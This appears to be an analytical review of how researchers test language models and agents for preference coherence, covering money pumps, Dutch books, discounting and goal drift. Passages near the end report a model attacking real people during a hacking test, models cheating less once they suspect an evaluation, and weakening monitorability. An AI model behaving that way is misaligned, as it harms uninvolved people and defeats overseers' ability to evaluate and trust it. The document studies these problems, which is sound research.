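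The test uses 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to a person feeling happier than ever before. Each model chooses between each version and each of 30 fixed statements, 20 times per pair, or about 420,000 questions per model. A model's score is the percentage of its 3,000 ladder-and-statement combinations in which it chooses every better version at least as often as every worse one.

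Across 16 models and settings, the average score was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time. In one example from the online slides for *Incoherent Values?*, GLM-4.5 Hybrid chose between human happiness and saving one alligator from death. At two of the six steps up the ladder, it became less likely to choose the happiness.

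For six models, the researchers compared answers with and without reasoning, meaning that the model works through the question in text before answering.

| Model | Score without reasoning | Score with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

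Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size did not help consistently, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 in both settings.

A model can score low on this test even if few of its preferences form cycles. Suppose it chooses one version over saving the alligator 90% of the time, but chooses a better version over saving the alligator only 80% of the time. It fails the test, but it still prefers both versions to saving the alligator. A cycle requires the percentage to fall from above 50% to below 50%. The average failure rate of 40.5% is therefore an upper limit on how often such cycles occur.

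The score also favours models with extreme preferences, because a model that always or never chooses the ladder outcome cannot fail. Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but its choices showed a statistically reliable trend in only 58% of combinations, the lowest percentage of all. A version of GLM-4.5 without fine-tuning had the lowest score, 10.1%, even though its choices followed a steady trend more closely than almost any other model's. The researchers calculated its preferences from its internal probabilities, so even a tiny dip counted as a failure.

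Random variation probably explains little of the inconsistency in the strongest models. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when researchers repeated a question, though models fine-tuned on a narrow task often did. Wording may matter more. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) tests four small models on 9,360 questions each and concludes that a model can be nearly coherent within one format but incoherent across two phrasings of the same question.

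### Impatience and reversals

Two studies of time preference are easy to mistake for tests of dynamic consistency. Testing dynamic consistency in people takes two sessions, as in Halevy's experiment, because their patience can change between sessions.

With a language model, the tester could skip the wait. If the developer has not changed the model and the prompt does not mention the date, a choice between a reward now and a larger one tomorrow is the same question on any day, so the answers should match apart from random variation. The tester could then detect a reversal between separate sessions just by asking that question and asking it again with both rewards delayed by ten days. Neither study makes this comparison.

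Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of eight choices between an earlier and a later payment. The later payment was always 20 cents in four weeks, while the earlier one, due in one week, fell from 20 cents to 13 over the list. Each model had to name the first choice at which it would switch to the later payment. The researchers sent each model between 464 and 676 requests, with instructions such as to be future-oriented, be present-oriented or act as a finance minister.

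The main measure was how much higher a model's average discount factor was under the future-oriented instruction than under the present-oriented one. The largest possible difference was 0.33, and only DeepSeek-Reasoner and Grok-3-mini came close to it. GPT-4o's average was lower under the future-oriented instruction, and Grok-3 gave the same answer every time.

Since the two delays never changed, the study measures impatience and how easily an instruction changes it. The format also hides some inconsistency, because a model that names a single row cannot switch back and forth. In one pair of exchanges, a DeepSeek model chose row 7 in one and row 5 in the other. This is not a preference reversal in the sense used here, because neither the delays nor the information had changed.

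Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, mainly looked for the parts of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, that influence its time preferences. They also gave four other models a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between money today and a larger sum later, and used the answers to estimate κ in the hyperbolic discount function 1/(1 + κt), with t in days. κ was between 0.0016 and 0.0025 for the models, compared with about 0.013 for people. At those rates, a reward loses half its value after 400 to 625 days for the models and about 77 days for people.

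This too measures impatience. The hyperbolic function implies reversals for any positive κ, but the researchers assumed that function to score the answers. They did not ask the models to choose again with both payments moved into the future.

They did find a different kind of inconsistency when they raised the later sum to see when a model would change its answer. Without written reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model changed its answer on 26 of the 27 items. With reasoning, it changed its answer on only 10, even though the later sum rose to 20 times the immediate one. For example, it chose $31 today over $620 in a week.

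In some cases the reasoning contradicted the answer. The researchers told the same model to play a heroin user and offered it $14 today or $280 in 19 days. It wrote that it would prefer the $14, then answered "later". In another case it chose $47 today over $924 in 160 days, but took the later payment when it rose to $925. Both times the model gave almost the same reasoning, all of it in favor of taking the money today.

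These examples come from small models playing a role, so they provide little evidence about stronger ones. But they show that a model's explanation may not match the choice that follows it, so asking a model what it wants may not be a reliable way to tell whether it is a resolute chooser or simply cares about its plans.

In a larger test, the researchers gave 30 models 960 prompts each. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years, sometimes with a deadline for using the money. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because its choice depended on which option came first in the prompt. The Claude models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 Mini and o3 chose correctly 95 to 100% of the time. An agent whose preferences reverse over time could still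 do well on this test, because it measures whether a choice serves a stated goal.

### Probabilities and bets

An exploiter can also take advantage of a person's inconsistent beliefs by using a Dutch book. This is a set of bets, at odds the person has stated, that together lose her money whatever happens. Unlike a money pump, a Dutch book does not require a sequence of choices.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's return would fall in various ranges. In the basic test, they asked about 14 ranges or combinations of ranges for each of 100 cases, with every question in its own session. Including variations, they collected 365,100 answers. In one especially inconsistent set, the probabilities were 40.00% for one range, 38.33% for the next and 81.67% for the two together, although the first two add up to only 78.33%.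 A bettor who staked a third of a unit on each of the two ranges, and a third against the combination, would make about 0.011 units whatever happened.

Andrews and Sarkar measure inconsistency by the largest profit a bettor could guarantee per unit staked. This profit varied roughly a hundredfold, from about 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the accuracy of the forecasts varied far less. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. Nobody can actually trade at these odds, so they do not treat the profits as money the models would lose.

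A model may also fail to act on the probabilities it states. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, found that models often bet against their own beliefs. When the models received new evidence, the probabilities they gave differed by up to 30% on average from a correct update of their earlier probabilities. Even models that were accurate or well calibrated on the task had these problems.

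More recent results are better, and in the medical diagnosis tasks of *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the strongest models' decisions differed only slightly from what their stated beliefs would justify. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) concludes that stated probabilities are fairly good measures of belief, especially for highly capable models. This matters for sequential tests because a tester has to know what an agent expects before inferring how it chooses.

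### Andrews's scoring proposal

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes scoring models by how far their answers violate the axioms of choice. The method relies on theorems showing that a set of choices satisfies certain conditions if and only if some utility function or set of probabilities could explain it. A tester therefore doesn't need to know the right answers. If a model passes, no further test of the same answers can show that they violate that standard of rationality.

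Andrews would test a model's preferences by asking it to spend a budget at different prices. Suppose a shopper spends $10 on each of two days. On Monday rice costs $1 a kilo and beans $2, and she buys 2 kilos of rice and 4 of beans. On Tuesday the prices are swapped, and she buys 4 kilos of rice and 2 of beans. On each day she could have bought the other day's basket for $8. If she always prefers more food to less, no single utility function can explain both choices.

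Andrews's preferred score uses the critical cost efficiency index, which the economist Sydney Afriat introduced in 1973. It counts a basket as affordable only if it costs no more than some fraction of the budget. The index is the largest fraction at which the choices stop contradicting each other. Here the index is 0.8 because the other basket always costs 80% of the budget, so the model's penalty would be 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

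The money pump index instead measures how much of the shopper's spending an exploiter could take. If the two sets of prices keep alternating, each day he can buy the basket she will choose the next day for $8, then sell it to her the next day for $10. He makes $2 for every $10 she spends, so the index is 20%.

Andrews mentions this index only as an alternative, because it can jump. Suppose Monday's basket had cost exactly $10 on Tuesday. The choices would still contradict each other, and the index would be 10%. If the basket had cost a cent more, she couldn't have afforded it, so the contradiction would disappear and the index would fall to zero. This makes the index awkward for training a model, since a tiny change in behaviour can change the penalty a lot. The efficiency index instead gives a perfect score at the exact tie, even though the choices still contradict each other. Andrews proves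 that this almost never happens if the tester draws the prices at random.

Not every calculated money pump is evidence of inconsistent preferences. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), a set of purchases admits a money pump if the buyer could have paid less in total by rearranging the same purchases among the dates. Suppose a woman spends her last dollar on a loaf of bread, then buys ten loaves at $2 each on payday. Buying ten loaves on the first day and one on the second would have cost her $12 instead of $21. Her purchases admit a money pump by this definition, though she just bought as much bread as she could afford each time.

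Some models already do well on the efficiency index. Andrews reports that Chen and colleagues found an average score above 0.997 for GPT-3.5 in 2023, across choices about risk, time, food and sharing with others. People score lower in comparable experiments. However, each task had only two goods and fairly few budgets, which left few chances for the choices to contradict each other.

Andrews would also test whether a model contradicts itself when the same problem is worded differently. He would keep the model's role the same within each set of questions, since a model playing a cautious retiree need not make the same choices as when it plays a gambler. He stresses that a perfect score is no evidence that a model's goals are good.

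### Whether next-word predictors must be exploitable

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that language models will always be exploitable. An agent picks the action it expects to satisfy its desires best, while a next-word predictor picks the description of an action most likely to follow the text it has received. Goldstein argues that these are different tasks, and that a system doing the second cannot always give the same answers as a system doing the first.

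One of his examples involves two claims, A and B. A model assigns a 40% probability to "yes" when asked if A is true, 40% when asked if B is true, and 80% when asked if A or B is true. These probabilities are consistent if A and B cannot both be true. But if the model always gives the most likely answer, it answers no to A, no to B and yes to "A or B".

Something similar can happen with preferences. If a model gives equal probability to Jay's three rankings, A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, its most likely answers are A over B, B over C, and C over A. These answers form a cycle even though each ranking is transitive.

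Goldstein assumes that an ideally rational model would be uncertain about claims of preference. Whether its choices form a cycle depends partly on how uncertain it is. If one ranking has a probability above one half, a model that always gives the most likely answer follows that ranking, so its choices don't form a cycle. A model that picks answers at random in proportion to their probabilities can always depart from the ranking, but perhaps very rarely. If it follows the ranking A-B-C in 99% of its answers, it will make the first swap in the standard pump, from A to C, only 1% of the time.

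The evidence suggests that such inconsistencies can be rare and that reasoning usually makes them rarer. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested models against the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and found widespread violations, but far fewer when the models reasoned more. Ajayi and colleagues found an improvement in five of the six models they compared. In Buchanan and Foster's test, four models had no cycles even without reasoning.

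A likely explanation is that once a model has worked through a comparison, the text it has written largely determines its answer. None of this refutes Goldstein, because no finite set of questions can prove that a model will never contradict itself. But if the remaining violations are very small, being exploitable in principle matters little in practice.

Goldstein allows that a model may avoid these problems within a single conversation, where it can see its earlier answers. He therefore thinks his results count mainly against treating the underlying model as an agent, and less against treating the model in one conversation as one. He also suggests that people might use money pumps to take resources away from a dangerous AI system. His distinction implies that this would be harder if the system remembered earlier offers.

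### A pump that nobody offered

Andrews reports that Chadwick, Kahng and Kipper (2025) constructed Dutch books and money pumps from language models' inconsistent probabilities and preferences. To construct a money pump from separate answers, the tester asks the model about A and B, B and C, and C and A, finds a cycle, and calculates a series of trades in which the model would lose money. But the model is never offered that series or told about it in advance.

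If a model does not know what offers will come later, even a real loss would not be evidence of irrationality. A sophisticated chooser that knows the later offers would plan for them and avoid the standard money pump, but it would still pay in the upfront one. Separate questions cannot test whether a model would look ahead in this way, because no later choice follows from any of them.

When choices are tested separately, an agent that nobody could pump may even seem exploitable. The graduate who had no preference between an orchestra place and a job in law might choose law over the orchestra in one session. In another she might choose the orchestra place with a $100 fee over law, and in a third she would choose the free orchestra place over the one with the fee. These answers form a cycle, but a tester would be wrong to treat it as a way to take her money, because it comes from a gap in her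 preferences. If someone offers her the trades in sequence and she follows Thornley's rule, she will not pay $100 to get back the place she gave up.

A real pump also needs an agent that will pay. The tests of gambles and values measure which of two options a model prefers, but not whether it would pay a small fee to swap for that option. Calculating a loss from those answers requires assuming that it would. A tester could check this by adding the fee to one of the questions, though the model would still not know about the rest of the series.

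It is also unclear whether separate sessions belong to one agent. Two sessions of the same model share their training, but neither has access to the other's choices, so they may be more like Rabinowicz's married couple than like Jay.

Whether inconsistent choices come from one session or several may not matter to someone who relies on the model. Suppose a company uses thousands of separate sessions to buy and sell on its behalf from the same account. A trader could offer one swap to each of three sessions, none of which has information about the others, and sell the company its own goods back for a fee. Each session might choose sensibly given the information it had, but the company would still lose the fee. Tests on separate questions are well suited to finding this risk.

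## Tests of agents over multi-step episodes

A recruiter has to make Jay several offers in a row to find out whether he looks ahead. The same is true for an AI agent, a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as comparing prices and placing orders. An episode is one continuous run in which the agent's earlier actions change what it faces later. During an episode, the agent can plan, remember what it has turned down and abandon what it set out to do, none of which it can do when asked separate questions. But the observer sees only a list of actions and has to infer from it both what the agent wanted and how it chose.

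### Inferring a way of choosing from a path

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, wrote a program that infers a person's preferences and biases together from the path they take through a small town. The town has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route towards the café, but it passes a donut store and she goes in. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the donut stores, and reaches the café.

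Alice's path is odd for someone with steady preferences. If she wanted a donut, the other branch was nearer, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking. It makes sense if she is a naive hyperbolic discounter. Suppose a donut gives her 10 units of utility on arrival and costs her 8 one step later, the café gives her 12, and she weights a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + t). From her starting point, the options look like this:

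| Destination | Steps away | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer donut store | 3 | 0.9 |
| Second donut store | 4 | 0.7 |
| Café, short route | 6 | 1.7 |
| Café, long route | 8 | 1.3 |

She takes the short route to the café. But at the door of the second donut store, the donut is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and the café, two steps further on, is worth only 4, so she goes in. Beth has the same preferences but foresees this. For her the short route leads to a donut worth 0.7, so she takes the long one.

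Alice's path also narrows the range of preferences she could have. With these numbers, she would have gone straight to the nearer donut store if the café were worth less than about 6.3 to her, and would have walked past the donuts if it were worth more than 18.

The program considers many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or non-discounting). Every agent picks an action with a probability proportional to e^(αv), where v is the action's expected value and α sets the noise. An agent acts at random when α = 0 and nearly always takes the best action when α is very high. Naive and sophisticated agents both discount afresh at each step. A sophisticated agent takes this into account when it plans, but a naive one assumes it will go on discounting from today's standpoint. The program then uses Bayes' rule to give more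 weight to the agents most likely to have taken the observed path.

For Alice, it infers that she is either naive or very erratic. For Beth, if she might not know that the noodle shop is closed, it also infers that she may have been on her way there. When Evans and colleagues asked 31 people to explain Alice's path and 40 to explain Beth's, with no background about either, false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more popular explanations than temptation. Temptation received the highest ratings among 120 people who knew that the walker had accurate beliefs and had already seen her choose the café twice, so knowing her preferences beforehand made it much easier to see how she was choosing.

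Watching a few more paths helps less. In one example, the same person went to a donut store twice and to the café once, by Beth's route. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, whereas a program that ignored time inconsistency would have inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the three paths, 54% also chose the café. With one answer per person, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so 54% is hardly different from an even split.

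### Why more observation does not settle it

The program could reach a conclusion because it considered only agents that pursue their preferences with a few familiar faults. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer could infer without this restriction. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, where the reward function specifies how much the agent wants each action in each situation. They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because some planner produces that behaviour whatever the rewards are.

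Alice's walk, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

- She wants nothing at all and simply follows this path.
- She wants to take exactly the steps she takes, and at each point she does what she most wants.
- She hates every one of those steps, and at each point she does what she most hates.

If we extend each description to cover everything she would do elsewhere, the descriptions make the same predictions in every town. More observation therefore cannot tell them apart. The proof already assumes an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation.

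Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, fails here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Any pair of a planner and a reward function has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour alone. The three strange accounts of Alice add almost nothing to that minimum, while an account with particular tastes and a particular bias would usually be longer. Reversing every preference and pairing the result with a planner that pursues the opposite of what it is given also adds very little. The argument depends on the programming language, and they concede that someone could design one in which the sensible account is the shortest, but such a language would have the answer built in.

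An observer therefore has to make assumptions that cannot be inferred from the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people must share many of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. The list of possible agents in the donut example is one such assumption. In 2018 Cundy and Filan extended the list with biases that come from planning in a hierarchy of larger and smaller steps. Others tried to learn the planner from data, assuming it was nearly rational apart from noise. These methods make the assumptions more flexible but still depend on them.

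A tester can ask an AI agent about its preferences, then restart it in a different decision tree. The proof still applies, because answers to questions are also behaviour. But the tester can rely on the fairly modest assumption that an agent with a simple choice between two things usually picks the one it prefers.

Even that can go wrong if the question is too far removed from the episode. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. During a test of hacking skills, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. In simulated versions of the episode, it often attacked even in situations where it said, when researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. So a tester should measure preferences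 through choices that have consequences, in the same kind of episode as the test.

### A test with every offer disclosed

Suppose a purchasing agent choosing among three hosting contracts prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A tester playing the supplier can use the two money pumps that catch opposite types of chooser. In the standard pump, the tester offers swaps from A to C, from C to B, and then back to A for $25. In the upfront pump, the tester first offers to let the agent keep A for $25, then offers B and C.

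1. **Measure the preferences.** The tester offers each pair of contracts many times, in both orders, and includes the versions with fees. Repeating this after the episode shows whether the preferences changed. An agent with no stable cycle cannot take this test, though it might take one built on a reversal over time or under risk.
2. **Disclose the tree.** The agent sees every offer in advance. The tester then asks which contract it would have after certain sequences of answers, and sets aside the runs in which it gets these wrong.
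3. **Record a plan.** Before the first offer, the agent states which plan it thinks best and, separately, what it expects to do at each offer. A naive chooser should give the same answer to both questions and then depart from it.
4. **Run both pumps.** They have to use the same contracts and fees, so that only the order of the offers differs.
5. **Offer a commitment.** In some runs of the upfront pump, the agent can first pay $5 to lock in A.
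6. **Keep or erase the memory.** In half the runs the agent has a full record of the episode. In the other half, it sees at each offer only the contract it holds and the offers still to come.

The tester should ask for a plan in only some of the runs, because the request could change what the agent does. Small additions to a prompt can have large effects. Andrews and Sarkar found that telling a model which procedure to use for its forecasts sharply increased the guaranteed profit from betting against it, while adding a summary of past data reduced that profit.

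The table shows what each type of agent would do if it made no mistakes. The resolute agent in the table has planned to keep A.

| Chooser | Standard pump | Upfront pump | $5 commitment | Effect of erasing memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Makes three swaps and pays $25 | Declines the fee, ends with C | Declines | None |
| Naive | Depends on its plan, may pay $25 | Declines the fee, ends with B or C | Declines | None |
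| Sophisticated | Swaps once and keeps C | Pays $25 | Pays $5 instead | None |
| Resolute | Keeps A | Keeps A for free | Declines | May take C |

Each of these patterns has other possible causes. An agent that makes all three swaps in the standard pump may be myopic, or it may say yes to everything, which is a plausible habit in a system trained to be helpful. The upfront pump distinguishes the two because, of the two, only the agent that says yes to everything pays the fee.

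An agent that pays the upfront fee may be sophisticated, or it may just prefer to end the episode early. To check, the tester can run a harmless version of the tree, in which the later offers are only worse versions of A. A sophisticated agent has no reason to expect to accept those offers, so it doesn't pay, whereas an agent that wants to end the episode early pays in both versions.

A naive chooser states a plan and then abandons it, although nothing unexpected has happened. Careless agents sometimes do this too, as do agents that lose track of their plan in a long episode. As in the experiments on people, the tester therefore has to compare how often an agent abandons its plans with how often its answers vary when the same question is repeated.

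Resoluteness is the easiest to fake, because an agent that refuses every trade will keep A in both pumps without having a plan. To detect this, the tester can include a swap that is plainly worth making, such as A for the same contract with $100 off, or give the agent a reason to plan on C, so that carrying out the plan requires one swap and then a refusal. A model may also have read about money pumps and recognise the offers as a textbook puzzle whose right answer is not to pay. Ordinary contract terms and unfamiliar names would make this less likely. Finally, an agent may keep to its plan simply because it cares about keeping to plans.

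Erasing the memory helps here because myopic, naive and sophisticated choosers all consider only what is still ahead of them. If an agent keeps A when it has the record and takes C when it doesn't, its choice depends on something in the record. It might be following its earlier plan, or a rule against accepting anything worse than what it has already refused. The tester must also decide how much of the tree to show, because an updateless agent that sees the whole tree, including offers it can no longer accept, could work out its original plan again and follow it without remembering it.

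The sophisticated agent pays at the first offer, so the tester never sees how it responds to the last one and can't confirm the prediction that it would have accepted C. The tester could check by starting some runs at the last offer. But if those runs include an invented record of earlier refusals, the agent may refuse again simply to match the record.

### How much noise the test can stand

Real agents also make slips. If a myopic agent follows its preference 90% of the time at each offer, it completes all three swaps in the standard pump about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). An agent that answers at random completes them 12.5% of the time. The table shows where runs end for these two agents and for a sophisticated agent that also slips 10% of the time.

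| Agent | Keeps A | Stops at C | Stops at B | Pays and ends with A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, 10% slips | 10% | 9% | 8% | 73% |
| Sophisticated, 10% slips | 10% | 81% | 1% | 8% |
| Random | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

A myopic agent is therefore 5.8 times as likely to pay in a single run as an agent answering at random, and nine times as likely as a sophisticated one. One run in which the agent pays only suggests that it is myopic. Two such runs in a row are 34 times as likely from a myopic agent as from a random one, so a few dozen runs should be plenty to tell them apart.

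The upfront pump gives less information per run because the sophisticated agent's first answer ends the run. The sophisticated agent pays in 90% of runs and the random one in 50%, so a single payment favours sophistication over random choice by a factor of only 1.8. Nine payments in ten runs favour it by a factor of about 40.

Short trees are better for this purpose. A myopic agent with the same rate of slips would complete ten swaps in a row only 35% of the time, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the agent had recognized the scheme.

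These figures assume that the slips are independent. If the tester estimated the 90% from separate questions, the slips may have a common cause, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first. They would then tend to occur in the same runs, and the myopic agent could complete between 73% and 90% of the runs. The runs may not be independent either. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time it sees the same prompt provides about as much evidence in 50 runs as in one, so the tester needs to vary the wording, the names and the order of the options.

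### Losses over time, on paper and in practice

No published experiment appears to have run this full test on a language-model agent, or even one of the pumps with every offer disclosed, though a little-noticed trial may exist. Two recent papers on betting come fairly close to the subject.

*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) calculates how much an exploiter could take from a forecaster by offering bets at different times. The forecaster considers each bet fair when it is offered, but together the bets guarantee a loss. This is possible whenever the forecaster's current probabilities differ from the average of those it expects to give after the next piece of news. If D is the total variation distance between these two sets of probabilities, the largest sure loss is D/(1 + D) of the forecaster's initial wealth, provided that the bets never risk more than that wealth. For example,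 if a model gives a shipment a 60% chance of arriving on time, but its forecasts after tomorrow's news will average 50%, D is 0.1 and the exploiter can take about 9% of the model's wealth.

The formula gives the size of the loss a tester should look for, but it comes from a proof, not from trades with an agent. It also applies to a forecaster that accepts every bet it considers fair. A model could stop accepting bets if it detected that the series was leading to a loss, and a sequential test should measure whether it does.

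*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* replaces the calculated bettor of earlier studies with an adversary that learns which bets to offer, and uses it to train models. Such an adversary could also be useful in a sequential test, since it might find pumps that no tester had thought of. But the paper's adversary searches for contradictions among probabilities, and does not give a model a tree of offers to plan through.

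### Goal drift

More researchers have studied whether agents keep to a goal over a long episode. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, built a simulation in which an agent manages a fund's shares, one quarter at a time. Its instructions give it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. It then receives news stories and emails that favour a competing goal, such as profit, but none of them contains an instruction to change goals. Every share serves one of the goals at the expense of the other, so the researchers can measure drift from the agent's purchases. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that serve its assigned goal when there is no pressure and 60% when there is, its drift score is 0.2.

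The four models tested are now old. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores under pressure ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. Telling the agent to pursue only its assigned goal and ignore the other almost eliminated the drift.

Drift of this kind isn't necessarily dynamic inconsistency, because an agent might reasonably treat an angry email from a pension fund as new evidence about what its employer wants. Another version of the experiment is closer to a test of planning. The agent is told from the start to pursue profit until the fund reaches a certain size, then switch to reducing emissions and sell its polluting shares, so nothing that happens later should surprise it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch in 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of pursuing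 profit. The models were generally worse at selling their old shares than at buying the right new ones.

An agent that had come to prefer profit would behave this way, but so would one that repeats what it has been doing. Arike and colleagues tried to find out which it was. When they replaced the profit phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so the length of the episode was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings, drift was high again and rose with the number of strings. They take this as a sign that the models were copying the pattern of their earlier replies. They acknowledge that the evidence is only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. A model that copies random strings also can't place any orders, so it gets a high drift score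 without having pursued profit.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with models that were current in late 2025. Apart from the older GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, none of the models drifted under pressure over 30 quarters, beyond small fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal while running, and showed them its whole record. Qwen3-235B and the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both with reasoning, usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to it. All of these runs continued the same 30-quarter record, so another record might have given a different ranking.

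The copying was weaker in a second setting, a hospital emergency room where the agent had to queue insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to put the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift after taking over from GPT-4o mini under the same kind of pressure. Menon and colleagues think the copying may have been weaker because sorting a queue is simpler than managing shares.

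Menon and colleagues also let each model pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote its original instructions to make reducing emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly did so when it could reason first. The models that kept pursuing profit may not have registered that their instructions had changed, and the researchers could not tell whether they had, so the purchases alone do not show that these models were resolute.

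In a money-pump test, an agent may therefore turn down the last offer just because it has turned down the others. A tester could check this by giving the agent a record of the same length in which it refused unrelated offers, say for office furniture. If the agent then refuses C as often as it does after refusing B, its plan to keep A probably has little effect on that choice.

### Following a plan

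Goal-drift experiments give the agent a goal and let it make its own plan. Other researchers have studied the plans themselves, mostly to find out why agents fail. In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software problems, with eight variations of the plan they were told to follow. Without an explicit plan, agents fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete. A poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Adding sensible steps early in a plan could also worsen performance, particularly if the steps didn't fit how the model would have approached the problem.

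The researchers supplied these plans, so an agent that departed from one was not abandoning a plan it had judged best. It may have had a better idea or reverted to a trained routine. Trained routines could also affect a money-pump test. A model that has learned to compare prices and take the better deal at each step might do so in the standard pump even if it had just stated a sensible plan.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) scores each run on how closely the agent follows its own stated plan, from 0 (not meaningfully) to 3 (almost completely). The score doesn't depend on the quality of the plan or the success of the task, and extra actions matter only if they prevent a planned step. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) uses a similar scale but is stricter about omissions. If an agent never uses a tool that its plan calls for, it fails even if the final answer is just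 as good.

Both scoring schemes allow for an agent that changes its plan along the way. If an agent explicitly revises its plan, *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* scores its later actions against the new plan. This works for testing whether an agent's statements reliably predict its next actions, but not for testing dynamic consistency, because a naive chooser could get full marks. Suppose the purchasing agent plans to swap A for C, then swap C for B and keep B. When it reaches B, it announces that it now plans to pay $25 for A, and does so. It has lost money in a pump even though it followed its current plan at every step.

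To detect dynamic inconsistency, the tester has to score the run against the agent's first plan and note what happened before each revision. A revision is usually good planning if it follows a failed search or an unexpected error message, but it is a preference reversal or a mistake if it follows an offer the agent already knew about. Researchers who keep full records of their agents' runs could probably make this distinction without running new episodes, though they would still have to find out what the agents preferred.

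### When the agent suspects a test

Agents increasingly notice when researchers are testing them, which is another possible weakness of all these experiments. UK AISI's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published on December 2, describes the institute's findings from testing models before their release. In one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, 2026). In the technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected.

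A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, or acting differently because of it. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's published findings on this in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states to judge whether awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice. It found such a link in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema points out that these percentages don't show the direction or size of the changes in the models' choices.

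*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), another LessWrong post, reports a simple experiment that measured the effect on behaviour. The author gave models a task designed to tempt them to cheat, and in some runs added a line at the start saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 cheated from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and it concerns one task, but a fall of 27 percentage points could obscure the result of a money-pump test. In the upfront pump, a fall that large would mean that the sophisticated agent paid in 63% of runs instead of 90%, not far above the random agent's 50%.

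The effect of suspicion is harder to predict in a money pump than in a test that tempts a model to cheat, where the model can easily guess which behaviour the testers would like to see. In the upfront pump, a suspicious model might decide that they want it to refuse the fee, because paying for something it already has looks foolish, or that they want it to reason backwards from the last offer and pay. Suspicion could therefore make a sophisticated agent look resolute, or a myopic one look sophisticated.

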